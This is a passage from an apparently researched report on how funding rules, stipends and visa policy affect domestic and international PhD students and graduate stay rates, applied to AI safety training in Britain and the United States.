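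The starting year also makes the fall look larger, because a temporary government fund had raised UKRI's intake in 2017-18 and 2018-19. By financial year, UKRI counted 6,867 new students in 2018-19, 5,938 in 2019-20 and 5,769 in 2021-22. About 85 per cent of that three-year fall came in the first year, when most students from outside the EU still could not get a UKRI studentship, so they cannot have caused that part of it.

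The provisional figures for 2022-23 were too low because universities register some students late. ArtsProfessional reported at the time that UKRI considered them "likely to be underestimates". UKRI now puts that year's intake at 5,240 if the year starts in August, or 5,562 if it starts in April. On those counts, the total had fallen by 17 or 19 per cent since 2018-19, not 28 per cent. If the late additions had the same mix of nationalities as the students already counted, between 3,000 and 3,200 of the new students came from the UK. The number of UK students would then have fallen by 33 to 37 per cent, not the 41 per cent that Times Higher Education reported.

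### Did international students take the places?

After Brexit, EU students had to compete with students from the rest of the world for the capped places, and probably lost some places to them. In the provisional figures, the number of EU students fell by 45 per cent over the four years, from 1,420 to 780, slightly more than the fall for UK students.

Students from the EU and the rest of the world together made up 37 per cent of the 2022-23 intake, above the 30 per cent cap. The cap depends on home fee status, which many EU citizens already living in Britain had, so they probably counted as home students.

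The pattern also differed between subjects. At EPSRC, which funds engineering and much of computing, the number of new UK students fell by 27 per cent between 2018-19 and 2021-22, from 1,980 to 1,445. Total intake fell by about 15 per cent, so fewer places explain roughly half of the loss. At the Medical Research Council, the number of UK students fell by 40 per cent and total intake by about 17 per cent, so the fall in the UK share of places mattered more.

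Altogether, between 510 and 630 fewer UK students started in 2021-22 than would have if their share had stayed at its 2018-19 level. The new rule probably explains much of this gap, since the number of students from outside the EU jumped in the year it took effect. But UKRI changed the rule for every research council at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Demand from UK students may also have weakened. Times Higher Education reported that doctoral loan borrowing fell by 12.3 per cent in 2022-23, though these loans are for people without research council funding.

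UKRI uses its annual survey to ask its AI centres how they applied the cap, so that it can learn what the change did. Knowing how many suitable home applicants the centres rejected would settle that question.

Crowding out could become more likely, because UKRI aims to keep its intake at about the 2024-25 level, except in the arts and humanities, where it will fall.

### When England closed AI scholarships to foreigners

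The British government made the opposite change to its £10,000 scholarships for master's courses that retrain graduates from other subjects in AI and data science. Universities had been awarding a growing share of these scholarships to international students. From 2023-24, new rules effectively limited them to applicants living in the UK.

Times Higher Education's *Universities fret over lack of UK interest in AI scholarships* (2024) reports that university leaders were concerned about weak demand from UK students. An interim review also reported concern that the tighter rules were lowering the quality of eligible candidates. This is consistent with the economic reasoning about what happens when a funder shrinks the pool of applicants, and the example comes from AI. But the evidence is university staff's opinions, and a £10,000 award towards a master's course is much less attractive than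 a studentship that covers full fees and a stipend.

### Crowding out at American universities

Borjas compared changes in foreign and native enrolment at American universities between 1978 and 1998. He took six snapshots, four years apart so that few students would appear twice, and estimated this equation:

N(i,t) = θF(i,t) + s(i) + π(t) + ε(i,t)

N is the number of native graduate students at university i in year t, and F is the number of foreign ones. s accounts for lasting differences between universities, π for national changes from year to year, and ε for everything else. The result of interest is θ, the change in native enrolment when a university enrols one more foreign student.

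For all natives together, θ was 0.05, or almost no effect, but the estimate was imprecise. It is compatible with anything from 50 fewer native students to 59 more for every 100 additional foreign students.

For every 100 additional foreign students, universities enrolled 42 fewer white native men but more Asian, Black and Hispanic natives. The drop in white native men was larger at the universities that spent most on teaching, and was about 61 per 100 foreign students at the top 2 per cent.

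These are correlations, and causation could run the other way. Universities may have admitted more foreigners because fewer white men wanted to enroll. Borjas replies that π already accounts for any national decline in interest, and that the losses were greatest at elite universities, which applicants would be least likely to avoid. He concedes that the best-qualified men may have chosen other careers and that universities may have filled their places with foreign students. This possibility would be especially serious in AI, where companies compete hard for the strongest graduates.

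Shih's data also combine master's and doctoral students in every subject. He reviews two studies that come closer to science doctorates. Regets (2007) applied the same method to science and engineering enrolment and found nearly the opposite: white native enrolment rose alongside foreign enrolment, while Asian native enrolment fell. Zhang (2009) looked only at doctorates and compared fields instead of universities. In science and engineering, fields that awarded more doctorates to foreigners also awarded more to natives, while other subjects showed the opposite. But a growing field attracts both groups, so this does not prove that foreign students drew natives in.

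### A boom in foreign students and a visa squeeze

Shih's own study comes closer to a natural experiment. Foreign graduate enrolment at American research universities grew by nearly 50 per cent between 1995 and 2001. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, new security checks slowed student visas, and foreign enrolment fell until 2005.

An improving university attracts both foreign and native students, so comparing their numbers directly would be misleading. Shih instead predicted each university's foreign enrolment from the countries its foreign graduate students came from in 1993 and the growth in the number of 18- to 30-year-olds in those countries.

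Suppose University A had 200 Indian graduate students in 1993 and University B had 20. If India's young population grew by 15 per cent, the method would predict 30 more Indian students at A and three more at B. If native enrolment at A then grew faster than its earlier trend, the extra foreign students are a plausible cause. He used the fall in visas for each group of countries in the same way for the years after 2001.

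In the 2015 draft, each additional international student brought in one additional domestic student. When visas were restricted, one domestic student was lost for each international student lost, though this estimate was less precise. The published study found a smaller gain of eight domestic students for every ten international students, according to Inside Higher Ed.

This result came mainly from master's students, who usually pay full fees, and the pattern was less evident for PhD students. The method also relies on the assumption that universities with many students from fast-growing countries in 1993 did not expand later for unrelated reasons. Shih allowed for each university's steady growth, but not for a sudden change such as a large donation.

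Jia, Khanna and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effects of China's College Expansion on American Universities*, used a different outside event, the huge expansion of China's universities that began in 1999. China's government set the number of places for each province and subject. The researchers identified the American universities that already drew students from the provinces and subjects that grew most, then compared outcomes there with outcomes elsewhere.

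For every 100 additional Chinese master's students, American universities enrolled about 26 more American master's students and 50 more from other countries, but about nine fewer international PhD students. The gains for Americans were therefore in courses that bring in fees, and the income did not lead universities to take more international doctoral students.

### Whether extra students produce more research

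A department that wins a large grant will probably publish more papers and hire more foreign students, even if the students contribute nothing to the papers. Researchers who want to measure the students' contribution need a change in enrolment that is unrelated to the department's funding, such as one caused by a recession in a country that sends many students.

In *Skilled Immigration and Innovation*, Stuen, Mobarak and Maskus (2012) studied fluctuations in enrolment at American doctoral programmes. Shih cites their work as evidence of a positive link between international graduate students and academic research in science and engineering.

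This result does not settle who should get a studentship, because an international student can add to a department's research but add no more than the domestic student who would otherwise have had the place. It is most useful where the place would otherwise have stayed empty, since excluding the international student then means losing their whole contribution.

Bound, Braga and colleagues (2021), in *The Globalization of Postsecondary Education*, expect that if American universities lost foreign doctoral students, they could not replace all of them with domestic ones, and that research would suffer even though fee income would not.

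### How a higher stipend changes who applies

The NSF Graduate Research Fellowship excludes students on temporary visas and its stipend has varied greatly, so it can be used to test how domestic students respond to money. Freeman, Chang and Chiang (2009), in *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering*, analysed records of more than 200,000 applicants between 1952 and 2004. They compared the stipend with the average earnings of college graduates aged 21 to 25, and the number of applicants with the number of people earning science and engineering degrees.

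The two series moved closely together. Between 1991 and 1999 the stipend rose by only $1,000 while young graduates' pay rose by about $7,600, and the share of graduates who applied fell. NSF then doubled the stipend from $15,000 to $30,000 over about six years. Applications rose from 4,852 in 1998 to 8,939 in 2004.

Freeman and colleagues estimate that a 10 per cent higher stipend brings 8 to 10 per cent more applications. It also raises the winners' average measured skill, mainly their test scores and grades. Increasing the number of awards lowers average skill only modestly, because many good applicants just miss out.

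Their method assumes that NSF did not set the stipend in response to events that were already affecting applications. The 1999 increase fits this assumption poorly, because a committee reviewing the fellowship recommended a higher stipend that year after a long decline in applications. Some of the later recovery might therefore have happened anyway. The job market for graduates also weakened after 2000, although the researchers tried to account for this.

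A more basic weakness is that the study counts applications, not people who start a doctorate. An American who already plans to do a PhD may apply for the fellowship because it pays better than an assistantship, and that application doesn't add a researcher to the country's total.

The estimate still gives a rough idea of what Britain's TechExpert scheme might achieve. Raising a stipend by 46 per cent, from £21,805 to £31,805, would bring 37 to 46 per cent more home applicants. A centre with 40 home applicants would then have 55 to 58. In the earlier example of a centre choosing ten students, that would raise their average ability from 1.27 standard deviations above the mean to about 1.47, which is still below the 1.79 reached with the ordinary stipend and a 30 per cent international cap.

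Students are more likely to apply after years in which NSF made more awards per graduate. NSF's planned cut from 2,500 fellowships in 2026 to 1,500 in 2027 could therefore discourage applicants for longer than a year.

### Return duties, green card delays and the 2020 restrictions

Scientists who leave a country may differ from those who stay, which makes it hard to measure how leaving affects their work. To address this, the economists Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie studied foreign students who came to American universities on Fulbright scholarships, which the US government supports. These students generally had to go home for two years after their studies, so where they worked depended partly on a funding rule. Kahn and MacGarvie compared them with similar foreign students who had no such requirement.

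Shvadron and colleagues cite this study when they caution that working in the United States may itself make scientists more productive early in their careers. If so, a duty to return changes where researchers work and may also reduce what they produce. The comparison is imperfect because students who accept a scholarship with a return duty may be keener to go home than those who avoid one, and some later obtain a waiver.

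Kahn and MacGarvie (2020) studied delays in permanent residence. The US limits green cards for each country, so Chinese and Indian graduates often wait far longer than others with the same qualifications. Waits have also changed over time, which lets researchers compare graduates who faced different delays. Shvadron and colleagues cite the study as evidence that immigration policy has a large effect on whether graduates stay. However, the Chinese and Indian economies were growing quickly while the queues lengthened, which gave graduates another reason to leave and makes the effect of the delays harder to isolate.

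In 2020 the US government also barred entry to some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions it believed supported China's military. Jia and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one by Jia and co-authors and one by Flynn and co-authors, on how US-China tensions have affected American scientists and the flow of Chinese PhD students in science and technology.

The effect of the 2020 ban is difficult to separate from that of the pandemic. When the ban took effect, consulates had stopped most visa interviews and many students were putting off going abroad. A good test would compare Chinese applicants from the affected universities with equally qualified applicants from other Chinese universities. But the US government did not publish a list of the affected institutions, and some students may have stopped applying because they wrongly believed the ban covered them.

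### Which results would hold for AI safety

| Study | What changed | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Higher Education and UKRI | UKRI opened full studentships to all nationalities | UK share of new students fell from 70 to 61 per cent | No unaffected group for comparison |
| Borjas | Foreign enrolment grew, 1978 to 1998 | No clear effect on natives overall, but 42 fewer white men per 100 foreign students | Cause could run the other way |
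| Shih | Foreign enrolment rose and then fell, 1995 to 2005 | Eight more domestic students per ten international ones | Mostly master's students |
| Jia and colleagues | China expanded its universities | 26 more American master's students per 100 Chinese ones | Concerns master's courses that charge fees |
| Stuen and colleagues | Doctoral enrolment fluctuated | Positive link between foreign students and research | Does not show who would have filled the place |
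| Freeman and colleagues | NSF changed its stipend | 8 to 10 per cent more applications for a 10 per cent rise | Counts applications, not new doctoral students |
| Kahn and MacGarvie (2016) | Some students had to return home | Working in the United States may raise early output | Students who accept a return duty may differ |
| Kahn and MacGarvie (2020) | Waits for green cards grew longer | Large effect on whether graduates stay | Home economies grew at the same time |

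The gains for domestic students found by Shih, and by Jia and colleagues, come mainly from master's fees, so they are the result least likely to appear in AI safety doctorates. A safety centre with 10 or 12 funded places is closer to the British case, where the number of places is nearly fixed and international students can displace home applicants. Strong demand from industry makes displacement less likely, because many of the best home graduates take jobs before they apply. That demand could also mean that a rejected home applicant still ends up in AI, though perhaps not in safety.

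Domestic students probably respond to higher stipends in AI, as they did in Freeman and colleagues' data, but the rise needed is larger. In that study, applications depended on the stipend relative to graduates' pay. If pay for AI graduates rose by 50 per cent and the stipend did not change, the stipend's relative value would fall by a third, and the estimate implies 27 to 33 per cent fewer applications. A £10,000 increase might therefore do little more than offset a few years of rising salaries. It would have more effect on students who already prefer research and only need enough to live on.

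Green card delays would very likely lead some safety researchers to leave the country, but which employers lose them would depend on what each employer can afford. A leading AI company can keep sponsoring a temporary visa for years or move the researcher to an office abroad, while a small nonprofit may be unable to do either. AI graduates also have good offers in several countries, so they may be less willing to wait than chemists or civil engineers.

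Where a researcher works may matter even more in AI safety than in the sciences Kahn and MacGarvie studied, because a few companies and universities hold most of the computing power and access to advanced models. A graduate who has to return to a country without these resources could still work on theory or openly available models, but one whose thesis relied on testing a company's unreleased systems might have to change subject.

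## Where graduates go: tracking studies and surveys

About three-quarters of the foreign students who earn American science doctorates still live in the United States five years later. Estimates for 15 years after graduation range from less than half to nearly three-quarters, depending on the method used. The longer period matters for AI safety because someone who leaves after five or six years may have only just become experienced enough to supervise doctoral students.

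### Following graduates through their publications

Shvadron and colleagues started with about 800,000 science and engineering dissertations completed at American universities between 1980 and 2019, then searched for the graduates' later papers. Scientific papers list each author's employer, so a graduate whose recent papers give an address in Singapore has probably moved there.

Many researchers share a name, which makes it easy to credit a graduate with someone else's papers. The team trained a machine learning model to tell them apart, using scientists who had listed their own degrees and papers on ORCID, a public registry. The model compares the subject of the dissertation with that of each paper and checks for clues such as the graduate's supervisor being a co-author. In a test on ORCID records, 97 per cent of the links it made were correct, and it found 86 per cent of the true links.

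About 10 per cent of the graduates who were still publishing worked abroad five years after their doctorate, 20 per cent after ten years and 25 per cent after 15. These figures include Americans as well as foreigners. Among AI graduates, 20 to 30 per cent had left the country within 15 years. Those graduates finished in the 2000s, before AI became a large industry, so their choices are weak evidence of what a new graduate would do in 2026.

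The team identified AI dissertations by having a language model summarise each dissertation and match it to a White House list of critical technologies. One entry on that list covers AI safety, trust, security and responsible use. Researchers could therefore use the same data to calculate a stay rate for graduates whose dissertations were close to AI safety, although probably few of them graduated early enough for a 15-year rate.

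### Asking graduates where they live

Every two years, the US government asks a sample of people with American doctorates where they live and work. *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) uses the 2017 answers. Of roughly 178,000 international students who earned science and engineering doctorates between 2000 and 2015, 77 per cent were still in the US. The rate was 90 per cent for Chinese graduates, 87 per cent for Indian graduates and 66 per cent for those from other countries.

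The 77 per cent figure includes people who had graduated less than two years earlier and others who had graduated 17 years earlier. Among the earliest graduates, who finished between 2000 and 2003, 73 per cent were still there.

The newest official figures come from the 2023 survey run by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency. Its *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of foreign graduates remained after about five years and 68 per cent of an earlier group remained after about ten. In computing and mathematics, the rates were 75 and 76 per cent. The overall five-year rate was 71 per cent in 2021, according to the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026), and the ten-year rate had not changed significantly.

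### Why the two methods disagree

Shvadron and colleagues count all graduates, while the official stay rates cover only foreign ones. Comparing them requires some arithmetic.

Suppose 100 people graduate and 45 of them are foreign, a share near the top of the range for American science doctorates since the early 1990s. After 15 years, 25 of the 100 work abroad. If all 25 are foreign, 20 of the 45 foreign graduates are still in the United States, a stay rate of 44 per cent.

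Some of the leavers must be American, though. *Expected stay rates of US and foreign doctoral graduates diverge with time* (2014) reports National Science Foundation data on US citizens who earned doctorates between 2001 and 2009. About 96 per cent of them lived in the United States in 2010. If 4 per cent of the 55 domestic graduates left, about two of the 25 leavers are domestic and the foreign stay rate rises to 49 per cent. In general:

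foreign stay rate = 1 − (L − (1 − f) × d) / f

L is the share of all graduates who left, f is the foreign share of graduates, and d is the share of domestic graduates who left.

The table applies this formula at each stage, giving a lower implied rate if every leaver is foreign and a higher one if 4 per cent of domestic graduates also left. The official five- and ten-year figures exclude social scientists, as Shvadron and colleagues do, which raises them from 73 and 68 per cent to about 77 and 70 per cent.

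| Years after the doctorate | Publishing graduates who work abroad | Foreign stay rate this implies | Foreign stay rate in the official survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 78–83% | 77% |
| 10 | 20% | 56–60% | 70% |
| 15 | 25% | 44–49% | 73% (2000–2003 graduates) |

The methods give roughly the same results at five years but increasingly different ones after that. Emigration by Americans cannot explain the gap at 15 years, because about 23 per cent of domestic graduates would have had to leave the country to produce it.

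A more likely explanation is that Shvadron and colleagues could track only people who publish. If the survey is right that 27 per cent of foreign graduates have left, and 4 per cent of domestic graduates have too, about 14 of the original 100 live abroad. They would make up 25 per cent of the graduates still publishing if those abroad were twice as likely to publish as those in the United States. That is plausible because American companies hire many scientists who then publish little, while a graduate who goes home may be more likely to take a university post.

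There is some evidence against this. In the first five years after graduation, those who stayed in the United States published slightly more than those who left. But the emigration figures include only graduates with at least five linked papers, so they miss people who joined a company and stopped publishing early.

The official survey may also miss people who have left. Corrigan and colleagues used the 2017 survey instead of the 2019 one because the National Science Foundation had warned that graduates abroad were less likely to reply, which could bias the results. However, if the true stay rate were 49 per cent, the survey would show 73 per cent only if leavers were about a third as likely as stayers to appear in it. Such a large error seems unlikely, especially as statisticians correct for some of the missing replies.

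O'Brien (2024), in *Most international graduates of American universities ultimately leave the U.S*, did not need to reach people abroad. He estimated how many international graduates from 2012 to 2020 lived in the United States in 2021 and divided this by the number of degrees awarded to international students. For doctorates, the result was about three-quarters. This supports the official survey for the first nine years but does not cover the period when the two methods differ most.

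The true 15-year rate for all foreign science graduates is therefore probably closer to 73 per cent than to 49. The 49 per cent figure may still be the better guide to how many remain in academic research, which matters to a country that needs more supervisors.

The difference greatly affects the case for reserving places. If 96 per cent of domestic graduates and 73 per cent of international ones stay, an international student has to be 1.3 times as productive as a domestic one to add as much to national capacity. If 49 per cent of international graduates stay, an international student has to be twice as productive.

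### Which graduates stay

Stay rates differ far more by nationality than by scientific field. The table compares graduates' plans with where people from similar cohorts ended up. The plans come from NCSES's *Postgraduation plans of U.S. S&E doctorates on temporary resident visas* (2026).

| Foreign graduates | Planned to stay (2016–19 graduates) | Still there after about 5 years (2017–19 graduates) | Still there after about 10 years (2012–14 graduates) |
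|---|---|---|---|
| All science and engineering | 75% | 73% | 68% |
| Computing and mathematics | 79% | 75% | 76% |
| China | 82% | 83% | 85% |
| India | 88% | 86% | 75% |
| Iran | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| South Korea | 68% | 50% | 45% |
| Taiwan | 80% | 68% | 66% |
| Turkey | 65% | 53% | 50% |

Iranian graduates are the most likely to stay in the United States, but the American travel ban now stops new Iranian students from coming. Chinese graduates also stay at high rates, although some American politicians have argued for restricting their visas on the grounds that too many go home.

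The Indian figures suggest that long waits for green cards affect whether graduates stay. In 2017, 86 per cent of Indian graduates from 2012 and 2013 were still in the United States. By 2023, the rate for 2012–14 graduates was 75 per cent. The rate for Chinese graduates from about the same years hardly changed, from 86 to 85 per cent. Indians face the longest waits, and Kahn and MacGarvie also found that green card delays affect who stays. The two surveys group fields and years a little differently, so part of the fall in the Indian rate may be an artefact.

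International graduates who stay in the US often become eligible for jobs that exclude foreigners. By 2017, 48 per cent of all international graduates from 2000 to 2003 had become US citizens, and another 23 per cent had permanent residence. A foreign student who starts a doctorate in AI safety could therefore take a government job that requires citizenship, though only after many years.

Social scientists leave much more often. Only 49 per cent of foreign graduates in the social sciences were still in the United States after five years, and the ten-year rate was the same. One reason may be that fewer employers will sponsor visas for political scientists. Much AI governance research belongs in these fields, so a country that trains foreign students in AI governance should expect to lose a larger share of them than it would in computing.

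### What earlier AI graduates did

CSET traced the careers of 2,000 AI PhD graduates and found higher stay rates than for science as a whole. About 90 per cent of the international graduates took a first job in the United States, and more than 80 per cent stayed for at least five years. Stay rates were above 90 per cent for students from China, India, Iran and Taiwan, and around 75 per cent for Europeans. CSET published these results in 2019, before the recent boom in AI salaries and the visa changes of 2025 and 2026.

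The publication data allow a rough check over a longer period. About 60 per cent of American computer science doctorates go to international students. If the same was true of AI graduates in the 2000s and everyone who left was foreign, a loss of 20 to 30 per cent of all graduates implies that 50 to 67 per cent of foreign graduates were still in the United States after 15 years. As in other sciences, this range probably understates how many stayed, because AI researchers tend to publish less once they move to companies.

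Most of the AI graduates who left went to American allies such as Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea, and fewer than 20 per cent went to China. Shvadron and colleagues found a similar pattern across science as a whole. Among 2015–19 graduates who left within five years, about half went to Asia and a third to Europe. China received 40 per cent of those who moved to East and South Asia, or roughly a fifth of all leavers.

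Around 60 per cent of the AI graduates went to work for companies. Among them, more than 40 per cent of the domestic graduates joined small companies, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of the international graduates. CSET attributes the difference to the cost and slowness of sponsoring a visa. Many independent safety organisations are small, so they may struggle to hire foreign graduates even when most stay in the country.

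### What a country keeps when a graduate leaves

A country can still use the work of graduates who emigrate. In Shvadron and colleagues' patent data, the American share of citations to these graduates' work fell from about 70 per cent for work done before they emigrated to 50 per cent for work done afterwards.

American organisations also account for 70 per cent of citations to research by graduates who never left, and 50 per cent of citations to foreign research in general. American companies therefore use an emigrant's later work about as much as they use other foreign research, and seem to gain no lasting advantage from the emigrant's years of training in America.

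If total citations stayed the same, a fall from 70 to 50 per cent would mean that American organisations used the later work 29 per cent less, so an emigrant's research would be worth about 71 per cent as much to the United States as if they had stayed. The earlier example, in which a domestic student had a 90 per cent chance of staying and an international student 60 per cent, assumed half as much. At 71 per cent, the international student would need to produce 1.1 times as much as the domestic student, rather than 1.2 times, to have the same expected value to the United States.

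This makes emigration look better than it is, since it counts only research. An emigrant no longer trains students in the country or advises its government. The people who leave may also differ from those who stay. In their first five years, graduates who stayed received 10 per cent more patent citations per paper, and their papers were 17 per cent more likely to lead directly to a patent.

### Why AI graduates stay or leave

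*Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) surveyed 254 people who had recently earned AI doctorates at leading American universities. A large majority had chosen the United States for the quality of its education. If they had not enrolled there, 73 per cent would have gone to work and 35 per cent would have considered a doctorate in another country. A job is thus the main alternative to a doctorate for AI graduates, which fits the British government's decision to raise stipends.

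Family was the most common reason for leaving. Asked to explain in their own words, half of the 43 people who worked abroad gave a family reason, about a third mentioned research opportunities elsewhere, and 23 per cent (ten people) mentioned immigration problems. When they rated a list of factors, 33 per cent called the American immigration system extremely relevant. These shares are imprecise because the group is so small.

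Of the non-citizens working in the United States, 60 per cent had had significant difficulties with its immigration system, compared with 12 per cent of those working in other countries who had had such difficulties with the systems there. Nearly eight in ten of those with difficulties in the United States said the problems made them more likely to leave. However, they had not left, so their answers are clearer evidence of frustration than of future departures.

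Those who leave may come back. Nearly everyone who worked abroad thought they were at least somewhat likely to move to the United States at some point. On average, they put their chance of moving to another country within three years at 42 per cent. A government could try to win back safety researchers who trained in its universities, and might have more success with those who left for a job than with those who left to look after a parent.

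The 2019 survey covered AI in general, and 58 per cent of respondents were US citizens. Safety researchers may care more about which organisations work on safety, which would make job offers a stronger reason for them to move than for the respondents.

### How well plans predict behaviour

Surveys of new graduates are quicker than tracking studies but narrower. NCSES asks people finishing doctorates where they intend to live in the following year, so someone who plans to spend two years as a postdoc in Boston and then return to Seoul would correctly answer that they are staying in the United States.

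About 68 per cent of South Koreans who graduated in 2016–19 planned to stay, but only half of a similar group were still there after five years. Turkish and Taiwanese graduates also left more often than their plans suggested. Among Chinese and Indian graduates, the share who planned to stay was within two percentage points of the share who stayed. The overall figures for plans and behaviour are close partly because these two groups make up about half of the total.

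Graduates who plan to stay in the United States may leave because an employer does not get them an H-1B visa or because a relative falls ill. Others decide to stay after planning to leave. Fewer than half of the foreign graduates from 2012 to 2015 had a definite job or research post in the United States when surveyed, but about two-thirds of a similar group were living there ten years later.

How analysts treat missing answers also changes the results. *Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates* (Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham, 2020) reports that 87 per cent of foreign computer science graduates intended to stay in 2017, while NCSES gives 82 per cent for 2016–19. NCSES counts people who skipped the question as not planning to stay, which probably explains most of the difference.

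Government visa records provide a separate check on the first step. *Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2026) uses records of foreign students who graduated between 2018 and 2022. Of those with doctorates, 67 per cent received Optional Practical Training and about 11 per cent moved directly to an H-1B visa. The total, about 78 per cent, is close to the share of new graduates who say they plan to stay.

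### Signs of change since 2025

In 2024, 75.8 per cent of foreign doctoral graduates intended to stay in the United States, a slightly higher share than in 2018, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*. They answered before the government changed its visa and research funding policies in 2025.

The first evidence of what graduates did afterwards comes from physics. The American Institute of Physics contacts new physics PhDs in the winter after they graduate and asks supervisors about those who do not reply. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports that 29 per cent of non-citizens who graduated in 2024–25 were living abroad, up from 16 per cent the year before. This was the largest one-year rise in the institute's data, which go back to the 1990s.

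The share of US citizens abroad also rose, from 5 per cent of 2022–23 graduates to almost 12 per cent two years later. Citizens do not need visas, so their departures suggest that cuts to research funding may also explain part of the increase among non-citizens. Mulvey writes that funding and visa changes have certainly influenced that increase, but the institute did not ask graduates why they left.

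It is too early to call this a lasting change. Daniel Gross, one of Shvadron's co-authors, told Zhang (2026) in *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate* that the share of graduates leaving had come close to the 2025 level before. He thinks another year or two of data will be needed. Some of those who left may also return after a postdoc abroad.

AI graduates probably reacted less strongly than the physicists, because most of them go to companies that have been hiring heavily, while many physicists depend on publicly funded research posts. But visa problems affect both, and academic safety groups rely on grants much as physics departments do. A safety researcher who wants a university career may therefore have more in common with the physicists than with AI graduates who join large companies.

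*Before the Exodus* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) found that the share of young biomedical scientists who were likely to remain in the United States had fallen by 21 percentage points in six months. According to the AAU, the survey questioned 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in March 2025. Respondents gave their current view and then recalled their view from six months before. People who have just had bad news may remember having been more optimistic than they were, so the real fall could be smaller.

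Another survey, by the Institute for Progress and NAFSA in August and September 2025, asked foreign students how they would react to specific policies. Among PhD students who were likely to stay, 49 per cent said they would be unlikely to try to stay if the government ended Optional Practical Training. More than half of the graduate students and postdoctoral researchers said they would not have enrolled in the United States without the programme.

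Both organisations favour more open immigration, and students who oppose a policy have a reason to exaggerate its effect. Some would find another visa or an employer willing to wait. Even so, if only half of those PhD students did what they said, about a quarter of the likely stayers would give up on staying. The question was about ending the permit, so the answers do not show how students would respond to a fee for it.

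Clemens and colleagues used survey answers like these to justify a scenario in which one-third fewer foreign graduates enter the American workforce each year. They estimate that this would eventually reduce the number of science and engineering workers with doctorates by 11 per cent. The estimate shows how much the country relies on foreign graduates, but the one-third reduction is hypothetical.

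### Stay rates in Britain and Canada

American stay rates do not easily apply to other countries. Nearly all American graduates remain at home, partly because the United States has the largest AI companies and pays the highest salaries. British graduates have more reason to leave, often for those companies, so the gap in stay rates between home and international graduates could be smaller in Britain. Foreign graduates can also work in Britain for three years without a sponsor, which should help more of them stay at first.

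British data cannot yet show whether this is true of AI safety. The main graduate survey reaches people about 15 months after they finish, when many are still in their first job. Tax records can show whether someone still works in Britain after that, but not whether they still do research.

FWD.us, an American group that campaigns for immigration reform, compared surveys from 2021 and 2024 of people who hoped to take advanced science and technology degrees abroad. The share who wanted to stay and work for at least four years after their studies fell in each of Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, while the share who wanted to stay for three years or less rose. More students planned to work in Britain and Canada after graduating, but the whole increase came from people who intended to stay only briefly.

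These respondents had not yet started their courses, and most were probably not going to do a doctorate. Plans made that early may change after several years in a country. But if these plans hold, the number of graduates who take a first job in Britain or Canada will be a poor guide to how many become senior researchers there.

Britain and Canada may also gain from researchers who trained in the United States. In Aiken and colleagues' survey, Britain was among the most common destinations for American-trained AI graduates who worked abroad. Of the respondents not already working in Canada, 76 per cent saw some likelihood of moving there during their careers. The equivalent figure for Britain was 71 per cent.

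The missing British figures would not be hard to collect for AI safety. York's safe AI centre admits about 12 students a year, so it could track each graduate for a decade.

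## Doctoral programmes and fellowships in AI safety and interpretability

York's first safe AI students started in September 2024 and will finish in 2028, so the centre has no graduates yet. Its research themes and partners are the best guide to what its students will be able to do. King's College London and Imperial College London run a similar centre, Safe and Trusted AI (STAI CDT), and the University of Edinburgh runs one for responsible language technology. UKRI funded all three, and its cap on international students applies to the places it pays for.

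| Centre | Students | First intake | Main focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAINTS (York) | 60 planned over five intakes | 2024 | Safety of autonomous systems |
| STAI CDT (King's and Imperial) | More than 60 over five intakes | 2019 | Systems that reason with explicit rules |
| Responsible language technology (Edinburgh) | More than 50 planned over five intakes | 2024 | Design and use of language models |

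### What students at the British centres study

Most of York's work concerns assurance, which means gathering evidence that a system is safe enough to use and presenting it so that others can check it. In its funding bid, which UKRI (2023) published in summary, York gave the example of an AI service that screens people for cancer. Clinics change their procedures and developers update the model, so someone has to show that the service is still safe after each change.

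SAINTS has more than 30 partners, including companies, regulators and charities, according to the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*. The partners offer placements, and some expect to offer jobs. One partner, the air traffic control company NATS, describes five years of joint work on safety-critical automation in the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*.

A SAINTS student could still write a thesis on frontier models, the most capable current AI systems. Students agree their projects with supervisors after the centre offers them a place, according to the University of York's *SAINTS CDT*. The suggested reading includes two well-known papers on safety problems in machine learning, alongside work on automated vehicles, medical AI and liability law. The centre also admits lawyers, philosophers and sociologists, and teaches basic programming to those who need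 it.

According to STAI CDT's *PhD programme*, the CDT focuses instead on symbolic AI, in which a system reasons with explicit statements and rules that people can read. Researchers can sometimes prove that such a system will never take a forbidden action. This is much harder to prove for a large language model, which stores what it has learned in billions of numbers.

Students at the STAI CDT have chosen a wide range of topics. According to profiles on the centre's website, one student works on interpretability and the robustness of language models, while others are developing crime prediction models for London and AI tools for young people's mental health. News items from the STAI CDT (2025) describe one student who tests how well language models write code and another who studies how robots can explain their actions.

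Edinburgh's centre works more directly on language models, but much of its research concerns how people use them. Its bid covered biased data, design, law and the risk that new applications reduce people's control over their own decisions. Its partners include Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the BBC. According to the University of Edinburgh (2025), each student gets about £17,000 for travel and equipment and can use the university's computing facilities.

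Interpretability and frontier models are therefore probably a minority of the work at York and King's, and perhaps a larger share at Edinburgh. York and Edinburgh together admit 22 to 24 students a year. If a quarter of them chose these topics and all finished, the two centres would produce about six such graduates a year from 2028. The quarter is a guess, but even half would mean only about a dozen.

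The other graduates could still help with frontier safety. Someone who has learned to find gaps in a safety argument for air traffic software could look for similar gaps in an AI company's argument for releasing a model. They would need to learn how language models fail, but a regulator might find that easier to teach than the habits of a safety engineer.

The STAI CDT is the only one of the three centres old enough to have many graduates, since its first students started in 2019. The jobs those graduates took would be the best available evidence of whether broad training in trustworthy AI leads people into safety research or into ordinary AI work.

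### How the King's centre continued without a new UKRI grant

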